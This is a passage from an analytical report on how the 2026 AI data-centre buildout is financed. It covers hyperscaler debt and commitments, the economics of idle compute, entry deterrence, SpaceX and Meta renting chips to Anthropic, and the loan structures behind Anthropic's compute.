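The Fed included a section on data-centre debt in its financial stability report for the first time in November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. This was about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe.) The Fed put outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion, and noted that private loans make the full amount hard to measure.

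Borrowing has grown much faster than some forecasters expected. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley projection that the hyperscalers' expansion would require roughly $1.15 trillion of debt over 2025–2028, with about $800 billion coming from private credit and only $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds. But according to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion of AI debt in 2026, which means at least $340 billion in ten months. The comparison is loose because the Fed and Morgan Stanley define AI debt differently, but it suggests that the largest firms have relied on their own credit more than Morgan Stanley expected, and that off-balance-sheet vehicles have added to ordinary borrowing rather than replaced it.

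The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments not recorded as debt at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom. That is nearly four times the recorded debt Barr expected the seven to have by the end of the year, which was over $800 billion. EconoTimes reports that their recorded debt had already passed $800 billion by mid-year. Cape Fear Advisors tried to reproduce the Fed's total for the commitments from the companies' filings for the period nearest the end of June and got $3.18 trillion.

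| Type of commitment | Total | Some of the largest amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet $707.0 billion, Nvidia $279 billion |
| Guarantees and backstops for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet $51.4 billion, Broadcom $29 billion, Meta $28 billion |

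Microsoft and Amazon account for almost none of the guarantees, but Microsoft has the most future rent to pay. Cape Fear used filings from before Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee, which would raise the guarantees' share of the total from about 4% to about 7%.

For several reasons, $3 trillion overstates what these companies owe in the ordinary sense. The Fed adds up future payments at face value, although a dollar due in fifteen years is worth much less than a dollar due now. If companies will pay a total of C in equal instalments over n years, and the interest rate is r, the present value is

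PV = (C ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

If the leases run for fifteen years and interest is 5%, $1.14 trillion of rent is worth about $790 billion today, and somewhat less after allowing for the delay before the leases begin. The total may also count some chips twice, because it can include both Nvidia's orders for parts and a hyperscaler's order for the finished chips. It also includes both Meta's rent and its guarantee on the Louisiana campus. In most of these contracts, the buyer gets something useful for the money, such as chips, electricity or a building.

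But the commitments reduce a company's freedom to change its plans. Many are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for the agreed quantity whether or not it wants it. The commitments have also been growing quickly. Early in 2026, the rating agency Moody's put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. By mid-year, Cape Fear's figure for leases that had not yet started was $1.14 trillion, although it covers a slightly different group of companies.

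### How much of the building is ahead of demand

A hyperscaler that builds before a customer has signed may still need the capacity for its own products. A new data centre can serve outside customers, the firm's own products, or neither. Published accounts don't separate the three, but Alphabet's give some indication of the split.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet's customers had contracted to pay it $567.7 billion for services it had yet to deliver, according to Rijo. If nearly all of this backlog belongs to Google Cloud, it equals about four and a half years of the division's revenue at the third-quarter rate. So customers have already signed up for a lot of the capacity that Google is building.

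Alphabet had promised to spend $1,055 billion, made up of $924.4 billion in purchase commitments and $130.5 billion in leases that had not yet started. The backlog is 54% of this sum. The cost of serving the backlog is a fairer comparison, since part of what customers pay is profit. Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36.2% in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). At that margin, serving the whole backlog would cost about $360 billion, or 34% of the commitments.

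Outside contracts equal between a third and just over half of what Alphabet has promised to spend. This estimate is rough because Alphabet's purchase commitments include video rights, which have little to do with compute, and because Alphabet will serve part of the backlog with equipment it already owns.

Some of the backlog is also weaker evidence of demand than the rest. For example, $16.8 billion of it is owed by Crux AI, a joint venture that Google itself partly owns. Barr pointed out that developers and start-ups use money from their investors to buy chips and rent compute from those same investors. They will eventually need paying customers to replace that money. But the roughly $100 billion that cloud companies and chip makers have invested is less than a fifth of Alphabet's backlog alone, so it can't explain most of the demand.

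A firm may itself use the capacity that outside customers have not reserved. Google DeepMind takes a large part of Alphabet's compute, and Search, advertising and YouTube also need chips, so a Google data centre could be full without any outside contract. Meta committed to Hyperion about four years before the campus was due to open, based on its own forecast of its needs. Beignet's lenders had to judge whether Meta could pay, but they had much less reason to ask whether its forecast was right.

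Google's existing equipment appears to be heavily used. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year, while Alphabet's depreciation on property and equipment rose 49%. Google Cloud's margin also widened from the previous quarter, whereas a large stock of idle chips would have tended to narrow it. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, concluded that Alphabet's problem was paying for its expansion, not a lack of demand. This is good evidence about the data centres now running, but not about those that will open in two or three years. Alphabet's capex grew 114% over the same period, and most of the depreciation on that spending has yet to be recorded. Its purchase commitments rose from $707 billion to $924 billion in three months, an increase equal to more than four times the quarter's capex.

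Premise 2 therefore holds if "ahead of demand" means ahead of signed contracts. At Alphabet, the uncontracted part amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars. There is much less evidence that hyperscalers are building more than they and their customers will use, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A firm that can build without waiting for a signature has an advantage over a neocloud whether its forecast is right or wrong. No one can calculate from these accounts how much of the building is speculative, because a chip that Google orders for 2028 could end up serving a customer, running Search or sitting unused.

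### What limits the borrowing

Since 2026, hyperscalers have increasingly had to convince investors, as well as themselves, that a new data centre is worth building. Alphabet expects capex of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the latest twelve months. If that grew by 13%, as it did over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet would still have to raise about $100 billion to meet its 2027 plan, more than it raised in the largest share sale in history.

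Higher interest rates alone probably won't stop a large firm from building compute before a customer has signed. According to 樊, the Fed found that yields on US government bonds had risen significantly since its previous report, which makes all new borrowing more expensive. But the extra interest that investors demand from investment-grade companies had changed little and was still below its long-run median. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, and an additional percentage point of interest on them would cost it $287 million a year. Its operating profit in that quarter was $40.6 billion.

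Investors are nonetheless paying more attention to the risk. BIS found that the cost of credit default swaps on hyperscalers had risen, particularly for those with lower credit ratings. A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond, and its price rises when investors think a default is more likely or want more protection. BIS attributed the rise to the amount of new debt and to doubts about how much the projects would earn.

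The size of the bond market could become a more serious constraint. Debt for advanced computing is already 31% of investment-grade issuance outside finance. If it doubled while other borrowing stayed the same, its share would reach 47%. Many funds and insurers try to limit how much they hold in one industry, so they would probably want higher yields to buy that much more. The largest US banks already have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles, utilities and others involved in the expansion, though much of that is not lending for data centres.

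Credit ratings matter too. For Hyperion, Meta was willing to pay more than $5 billion in extra interest, partly to keep $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet. This works only as long as rating agencies and shareholders don't treat the debt as Meta's. Moody's has already warned that the lease commitments hyperscalers report may understate their economic risk. If the agencies counted such leases and guarantees in full, a joint venture would do little to protect a company's rating and would still cost more than a bond.

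Shareholders can react faster than lenders or rating agencies. The day after Alphabet reported its second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, its shares fell 12.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the loss in market value during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, more than five times what Alphabet had raised in June. Besides the spending, slow growth in search advertising and a fall in the value of its investments disappointed investors. When its share price is lower, a company has to sell a larger part of itself to raise the same amount, which leaves existing owners with a smaller stake.

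Weaker borrowers are closer to the limit. The riskier debt from data-centre deals is held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private lenders. The business development companies were already under strain in the autumn of 2026. According to 樊, the Fed found that their prices had fallen, funds were still restricting withdrawals and more money was leaving than coming in. If these lenders pull back, a developer or neocloud without a strong backer could lose its financing while Alphabet could still sell bonds. Tighter credit could slow the whole industry and leave the hyperscalers with a larger share of it.

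Lenders already determine how fast many neoclouds can build, but not yet how fast Alphabet can. Alphabet kept to its 2026 spending plan despite two quarters of negative free cash flow. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited, and the large cloud companies had not yet passed the telecommunications companies of the 1990s in cumulative investment or borrowing. That leaves the strongest firms room to borrow more. Slowing down would be harder, because they have already committed to years of payments for chips, power and rent, which they will owe even if investors lose interest.

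## Stockpiling compute: what spare capacity is worth and what it costs

A firm that commits to chips and power years in advance will sometimes have more than it can use. Stockpiling means acquiring chips, sites or power beyond both present need and contracted demand. If Google builds a data centre without a tenant and uses it to run Search, that is not a stockpile, and neither is a half-empty data centre whose tenant pays for all of it. The definition covers both deliberate reserves and capacity left over because a firm overestimated its sales, since both can leave the same amount unused.

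### What a firm can hold in reserve

Idle chips are the most obvious reserve, and they lose value fastest. With computation per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years, the price of a given amount falls each year by

1 − 2^(−1/2.5) ≈ 24%

A firm that buys chips a year before it needs them could have saved about a quarter of their price by waiting.

Outsiders can rarely tell how many chips are idle. The news site The Information put utilisation at SpaceX's Colossus sites at around 11%, from which *Google Is Paying SpaceX $920M a Month for GPUs* infers that only about 60,000 of the 550,000 chips there were working in early 2026. But the 11% is probably the share of the chips' theoretical speed achieved in training, as the comparison figures of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google seem to be. In that case, every chip could have been switched on but running well below its theoretical speed. SpaceX did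 have some spare capacity, since its listing documents described renting to Anthropic as a way to earn money from idle compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

A company can also give spare chips work it could do without, such as extra experiments or a slightly better ranking of posts. These chips lose value as fast as idle ones, but they produce some value in the meantime, and the company can reassign them when a better use appears. It is hard to say which chips belong in this group. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that the chips Meta uses outside its frontier lab earn excellent returns, so the chips running its recommendation systems may not be spare.

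A firm can reserve chips before they are made. The reservation does not age, and it does not become obsolete if the firm can take whichever generation is current at delivery. The firm can still lose money if demand falls and the supplier refuses to cancel or postpone the order.

Powered sites without chips keep their value best, since buildings and grid connections last for decades. They also take the longest to get. According to *Google Is Paying SpaceX $920M a Month for GPUs*, a conventional data centre takes two to four years from planning to opening and the wait for a US grid connection exceeds five years, while Nvidia delivers chips in 36 to 52 weeks. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing Anthropic's listing documents, reports that for some of its own infrastructure the company already secures data-centre space early and delays ordering chips until it knows better what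 it will need. Sites can also become outdated, because newer chips may need more power per rack or different cooling.

### The shortage of 2026

The profitability of a compute reserve depends heavily on rents, which were extraordinarily high in 2026. That spring, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google Cloud would have earned more with enough compute. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew eightyfold, so even subscribers paying $200 a month hit usage limits at busy times. In a confidential draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

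Developers that needed chips immediately had to pay a premium. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google brought in three and four times as much per megawatt as its competitors charged. They estimated the price of this new kind of deal at about $50 billion a year per gigawatt.

By late November, rents for Nvidia's AI chips had started to fall. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from between $15 and $15.50 per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. That was roughly what its largest customers paid. Market prices compiled by the index provider Ornn were also falling, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). The B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had dropped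 24% from its October high to $10.87 an hour. The B200 was down 8.8% from early November, at $9.07, and the older H200 was down 16%, at $6.53.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the average price it charges to rent out chips was still rising. Deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, but some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has a financial interest in high rental prices, but his claim is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figures. Those show price cuts only for small clusters, whereas frontier developers mostly want large ones.

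### What an idle gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, with about $28 billion going to computing equipment and $13 billion to buildings and power equipment. Suppose a firm finishes the campus a year before anyone needs it. The buildings last 20 years, and the firm's capital costs 6% a year.

| Cost of the idle year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment loses 24% of its value | 6.8 |
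| Buildings and power equipment lose a twentieth of theirs | 0.7 |
| Interest on $41 billion | 2.5 |
| Total | about 10 |

The result depends mostly on how fast the chips lose value. The idle year costs about $12.4 billion if the firm instead spreads the chips' cost evenly over three years, and $7.8 billion if it spreads the cost over six.

The owner bears this cost, L, whether or not a customer comes. If one does, the owner collects a year's rent, R, and pays running costs, c, for electricity, staff and repairs. Building a year early is worthwhile if the probability of finding a customer, p, satisfies

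p > L ÷ (R − c)

If $50 billion is three to four times the ordinary rent, the ordinary rent is $12.5–16.7 billion. With running costs of $1 billion, rent of $12.5 billion would leave a margin of 32% before interest in this example. That fits another SemiAnalysis estimate, that ordinary providers of rented chips have a gross margin of about 30%.

| Rent | $ billion per gigawatt-year | Probability needed |
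|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, lower estimate | 12.5 | 87% |
| Ordinary, higher estimate | 16.7 | 64% |
| Market price of B200s, late November 2026 | 32–40 | 26–32% |
| SpaceX's large contracts | 50 | 20% |

The November figure assumes that a gigawatt powers 400,000 to 500,000 chips and that the owner rents out all of them around the clock. Renting out that many chips continuously would be difficult at prices set by much smaller deals.

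A builder has to be almost certain of finding a customer at the lower ordinary rent, which is roughly the standard lenders apply to neoclouds, but needs only a one-in-five chance of finding one at SpaceX's prices. Nobody building in 2025 knew what rents would be in 2026, though, and if enough firms build in the hope of shortage rents, the added capacity will prevent the shortage.

Low-value work reduces the risk considerably. If it could earn $5 billion after running costs in a year when the spare chips had no customer, the probability needed at SpaceX's prices would fall from 20% to 11%.

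A site without chips is much cheaper to hold. Interest and wear on the $13 billion of buildings and power equipment cost about $1.4 billion a year. If the owner could install chips in time to collect SpaceX's rent for a year during a shortage, it would make about $39 billion after that year's costs, so even a 4% chance of doing so would justify keeping the site. Getting the chips in time would be difficult because everyone else would be ordering them too. SpaceX may have built its own sites for far less. The first two Colossus II clusters cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The figure appears to exclude the chips.

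### Why a firm might want spare capacity

Spare compute lets a developer decide later how to use it. The developer cannot know today whether a training method will work next year, or how many people will want the resulting model, and the more uncertain its needs are, the more valuable spare compute is. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues make this argument about Meta, which can use new capacity to train frontier models, improve its advertising, run other companies' models for customers, or rent out the chips. Meta can keep ordering compute because if one of these uses disappoints, it still has the other three.

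Firms also stockpile compute to avoid running short. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the ratio had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less that quarter. Keeping a gigawatt idle would have cost it $2.5 billion, so on these numbers a large reserve of chips would have been more expensive than renting at short notice. The comparison leaves out the customers Anthropic lost or turned away while it was short of compute.

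### Can a stockpile keep rivals out?

A firm might also build spare capacity to discourage competitors. Economists have studied this strategy since the 1970s, mostly in manufacturing. Michael Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, described an established firm that keeps more capacity than it uses. If a newcomer enters the market, the firm can increase output and push the price below what the newcomer needs to survive. Potential newcomers foresee this and stay away, so the extra capacity remains idle.

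However, the established firm may not want to carry out its threat. Once a newcomer has arrived, sharing the market at a decent price may be more profitable than flooding it. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit therefore asked what the firm would choose to do after entry. The firm can't recover the money it has spent on capacity, so only the running cost matters to its decision. It is therefore willing to produce more, and sell at a lower price, than if it still had to pay for the capacity.

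Suppose, for example, that the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 30 to build and 10 to run. A newcomer must also spend 200 to get started. An established firm that faced no threat of entry would build 30 units. A newcomer facing those 30 would do best to build 15. The price would then be 55, and the newcomer would make 15 on each unit, or 225 in all. That is more than the 200 it spent to get started, so it would enter. If the established firm builds 32 units instead, the newcomer's best choice is 14, which would earn 196, so it stays out. Building the two extra units reduces the established firm's profit from 900 to 896, while letting the newcomer in would have reduced it to 450.

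The established firm runs all 32 units even without a rival. In Dixit's basic model, capacity can deter entry, but the firm always uses all the capacity it builds. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer (1985), in *Holding Idle Capacity to Deter Entry*, showed that idle capacity can also deter entry under different assumptions about how demand responds to price, so Spence's version is possible but shouldn't be expected everywhere.

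AI chips fit part of this theory well. They cost a lot to buy and little to run, so an owner with idle chips is better off renting them out at almost any price. This makes the threat of a price war believable.

The deterrence argument fails, however, when demand outruns capacity. In 2026 owners had little spare compute to flood the market with, and rents at three or four times the usual level gave newcomers a strong reason to enter. Rapid growth also makes today's stockpile small compared with next year's market, and a newcomer with the latest chips can soon undercut an incumbent that has old ones. A company that builds for its own models may not care much what rents are. SpaceX's lab, for example, built Colossus to train Grok. Finally, each of the several large owners would pay the full cost of its own idle chips while all of them benefited from the reduced competition, so each would prefer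 that another did the stockpiling.

A company can also buy up scarce chips or power to keep them from a rival. Deterrence relies on the threat of a glut, but this strategy works only while supply is so short that the rival cannot get them elsewhere. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary buying, because a company that orders every available chip for its own use also leaves fewer for others. SpaceX has instead rented chips to two of its rivals, and Meta has considered doing the same.

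In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn of Sequoia Capital attributes overbuilding to competition among the owners. He imagines a company that controls the only AI business in the world and knows that AI will be as important as the internet. It would still build slowly, to learn from early data centres and adapt later ones to better chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build fast because each fears that the others will get ahead. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Building early costs a firm $10 billion, and a firm that builds alone takes $25 billion of profit from its rival.

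| | Amazon waits | Amazon builds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft waits | Neither gains or loses | Microsoft loses 25, Amazon gains 15 |
| Microsoft builds | Microsoft gains 15, Amazon loses 25 | Each loses 10 |

Microsoft and Amazon are each better off building whatever the other does, so both build, and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had waited. Cahn adds that overbuilding may be rational as a defence, because only firms that can absorb large write-offs can stay in such a race. A strong balance sheet would then help a firm stay in the race as well as borrow cheaply.

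Cahn explains well why nobody wants to slow down first, but treats much of the construction as defensive waste. In 2026, Google appeared to be using nearly all its computing capacity and still turning away business. Cahn also expected competition among the cloud companies to lower prices for start-ups, but start-ups paid record rents. Spare capacity and lower prices could still come later, when the data centres now under construction open.

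### How SpaceX became a landlord

SpaceX had surplus chips partly because some of them did not suit its own needs. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Grok also had far fewer users than the leading chatbots. Anthropic, which had too few chips for its customers, could use Colossus 1 as it was.

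The contract has grown several times since May 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced it through both companies' filings. Anthropic first announced that it would use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at two sites, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. After the first three months, either company could end it on 90 days' notice. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029. Neither company can give notice under the two current agreements before January and March 2027, respectively, so the earliest they could end is April and late May.

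Google's contract is smaller but more expensive per chip. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month until June 2029 for 110,000 chips, a total of about $30 billion. That works out to $11.46 per chip-hour, compared with $5.27 under Anthropic's June terms, though many of Anthropic's chips were older. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. Musk says Google wants more compute from SpaceX (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

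SpaceX itself asked for the short notice period. Musk wrote in May that he had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight. A few days later, SpaceX used the clause to persuade the US securities regulator that the company did not have to file the contracts. SpaceX argued that its business did not substantially depend on them, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

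Few companies could offer such terms. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had never seen a rental agreement so large and so short, and a neocloud's lenders would not accept one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford such a deal, but they have preferred to use their compute to win longer-term business. A firm that can build without a contract can therefore also sell flexibility, at a very high price during a shortage.

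### Meta's move towards selling compute

Meta has always built data centres for its own products. In July 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was creating a cloud business to sell its excess compute. Later that month, Meta was in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026). The preliminary discussions concerned a two-year agreement worth more than $10 billion, with monthly payments, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026).

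Such a deal would use a small part of Meta's capacity. At SpaceX's prices, $5 billion a year pays for about 100 megawatts, and Meta's two largest campuses alone had 2.5 gigawatts under construction in July. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues did not see the plan as a sign that Meta had built too much. Meta had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from other companies in the first half of the year, and they expected Meta to speed up.

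Meta has reasons both to rent out chips and to keep them. Its costs rose 68% in the year to the third quarter, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%, according to Meta (2026). Renting out chips at 2026 prices would help cover these costs. But Meta released its first frontier model in that quarter and will want compute for the model's successors. A lease with a 90-day exit would let Meta earn rent now and move the chips to its own lab later.

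### Do the chips come back?

Both companies started with compute for their own use, found that others valued some of it more, and moved towards renting it out. To that extent, stockpiled compute spreads to other firms. High rents make hoarding expensive. If SpaceX took back all the capacity it rents to Anthropic once deliveries were complete, it would give up about $37 billion a year, and Grok would have to earn more than that from the same chips for SpaceX to come out ahead. In the third quarter, SpaceX already got 34.5% of its revenue from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

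Renting compute to Anthropic disperses its use, but SpaceX keeps ownership and, from 2027, can take back control in three months. It would be most likely to do so when compute is scarcest, which is also when Anthropic would have the most trouble replacing it. An owner might also accept a large loss of rent if it believed its own lab was close to a breakthrough or wanted to prevent a competitor's.

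No one has tested this yet, since neither side can give notice before January. The only capacity reported to be going back is a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that the tenant, Anthropic, no longer wants. Anthropic will not renew its lease, and SpaceX is offering the chips to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price, according to 钛媒体. A short lease protects the tenant too, if cheaper chips become available.

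SpaceX's terms are also unusual. According to KSL, Anthropic said in September that about 80% of its planned $518 billion of infrastructure spending either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their $161.2 billion of equipment leases unless the other defaults. Owners can therefore take chips back at short notice in only part of the market, though that part supplied much of Anthropic's growth in 2026.

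### Who would hold the machines after a bust

If demand for compute fell sharply, rents could drop below what neoclouds owe their lenders. American railways went through something similar in 1873. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed that September because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and about a quarter of the country's railways went bankrupt in the following years. The Northern Pacific's bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares and became its owners. Trains used the track for generations afterward.

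Telecommunications companies repeated the pattern around 2000. They laid cable based on forecasts that internet traffic would double every 100 days, while new equipment was doubling the capacity of each fibre every 18 months. More than 90% of the fibre went unused, and Global Crossing and 360networks went bankrupt, according to *Google Is Paying SpaceX $920M a Month for GPUs*. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010, so later buyers could use what they had bought cheaply for years.

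Computing equipment would lose its value much faster than railway track. If prices kept falling at 24% a year, the $28 billion of equipment on a one-gigawatt campus would be worth about $9 billion after four years, and less in a glut. Only the sites and their power connections would last the way track does, so a firm that bought a bankrupt campus late in a long slump would mainly be buying those.

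The contracts would determine who bore the losses. Tenants on 90-day terms could leave SpaceX with empty data centres. Under its long contracts, Anthropic would have to keep paying for compute it did not need, and if it ran out of money, the owners would get their capacity back. Lenders would take over much of what the neoclouds had pledged as collateral, and would call on the guarantees given by chip makers and hyperscalers.

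Lenders generally don't want to run data centres, so they would look for buyers, most likely firms with large profits from other businesses. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had nearly closed to companies whose revenue depends on AI data centres, and predicted mass failures among more than 200 neoclouds. He may be biased because SpaceX competes with them, but Anthropic's filing contains a similar warning. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money.

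In a bust, the hyperscalers would suffer large write-offs but would seldom have to sell assets, because they have income from other businesses, such as search and online retail. The railway and telecoms companies of earlier busts had no such businesses to support them. A bust would therefore probably leave the hyperscalers with a larger share of the world's compute, even as it made that compute cheaper to rent.

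## Developers that rent: whose credit they use and what hold the owners gain

A developer without a hyperscaler's profits can still obtain a lot of new compute if someone will lend against its promise to pay. Anthropic, for example, announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, outside lenders had committed almost that much in debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They agreed to much of it early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly.

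### The loans for Anthropic's chips

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

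The lenders split the debt into three tranches, or classes, which carry different risks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, Broadcom pays whatever the vehicle still owes the A1 and A2 lenders, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing.

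### What Broadcom's backstop is worth

The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to the A2 lenders, because they are also repaid before the B lenders and would have accepted a lower rate for that alone.

The backstop's true value could be much lower. In the example above, the B lenders lose all their money. Without Broadcom, the A1 and A2 lenders would have lost $10 billion of their $30 billion, or a third. If lenders charged in proportion to their expected loss, the A2 lenders would have charged about a third of B's extra interest, or 0.9 points, without a backstop. Broadcom's backstop would then save about $220 million a year on that tranche, and priority in repayment would explain the rest of the gap. This is only an illustration, because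 real lenders also charge for uncertainty.

The bound accounts for the interest rate on the debt but not the amount borrowed. Lenders bought $4.5 billion of Anthropic's debt at 8.5% without Broadcom's help, but they might have wanted a much higher rate to buy $34.5 billion of it, or refused. The backstop may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic than the interest it saved.

### Google's support for the buildings

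The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) reports that lenders would not finance buildings of this size on Fluidstack's promise to pay rent alone. So Google promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stopped paying.

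| Site | Capacity (MW) | Debt ($bn) | Google's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 | 3.2 | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | 207 | 1.7 | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 | 1.3 | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | 245 | 3.3 | All the rent, with no disclosed cap |
| Meridian Arc | 430 | 5.7 | Follows the rent, with a peak of about $7.8 billion |

At the first three sites, Google guaranteed exactly as much as the landlord had borrowed, which was only 14–48% of the rent due under the leases. So the guarantee protects the landlord's lenders much better than the landlord's profit. If Fluidstack defaults in the first six years, Google must take over the lease. After that, Google can pay a fee tied to the remaining debt and leave.

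Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Epoch AI suggests that lenders were worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise.

In return, Google received rights that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf, the landlord at Lake Mariner, and about 5% of the landlord at Barber Lake. It also gets buildings where it can install its chips. *Neoclouds* argues that companies Nvidia has invested in have little incentive to host a competitor's hardware, which leaves Google with Fluidstack and former bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf.

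### Whose credit it was

Broadcom or Google supported $45.2 billion of the $49.7 billion, or 91%. For the remaining $4.5 billion, lenders relied on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, but a large company that profits when Anthropic installs more TPUs backed most of the money with its own credit. A developer without such a supplier might have raised far less.

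The case is also weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first appears. Anthropic's partners built ahead of its revenue, but the lenders already had a five-year lease signed by Anthropic. Anthropic took the same risk as a hyperscaler that builds without a tenant, because it promised to pay for the chips whether or not its customers came.

Anthropic's credit has since improved. It had $131 billion on hand by late October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion directly with TeraWulf in Kentucky, without Fluidstack or a guarantee from Google. Yet when banks and Blackstone announced a second vehicle to buy chips for Anthropic that month, Broadcom again supported it. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a promise about the chips'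 residual value, equal to the part of the $63 billion that has first claim on repayment. Lenders still had a larger company's credit behind the safer part of the debt, even though Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion a quarter.

A developer can also lose such support, and Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers might then deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a data-centre lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

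### Suppliers that finance their own customers

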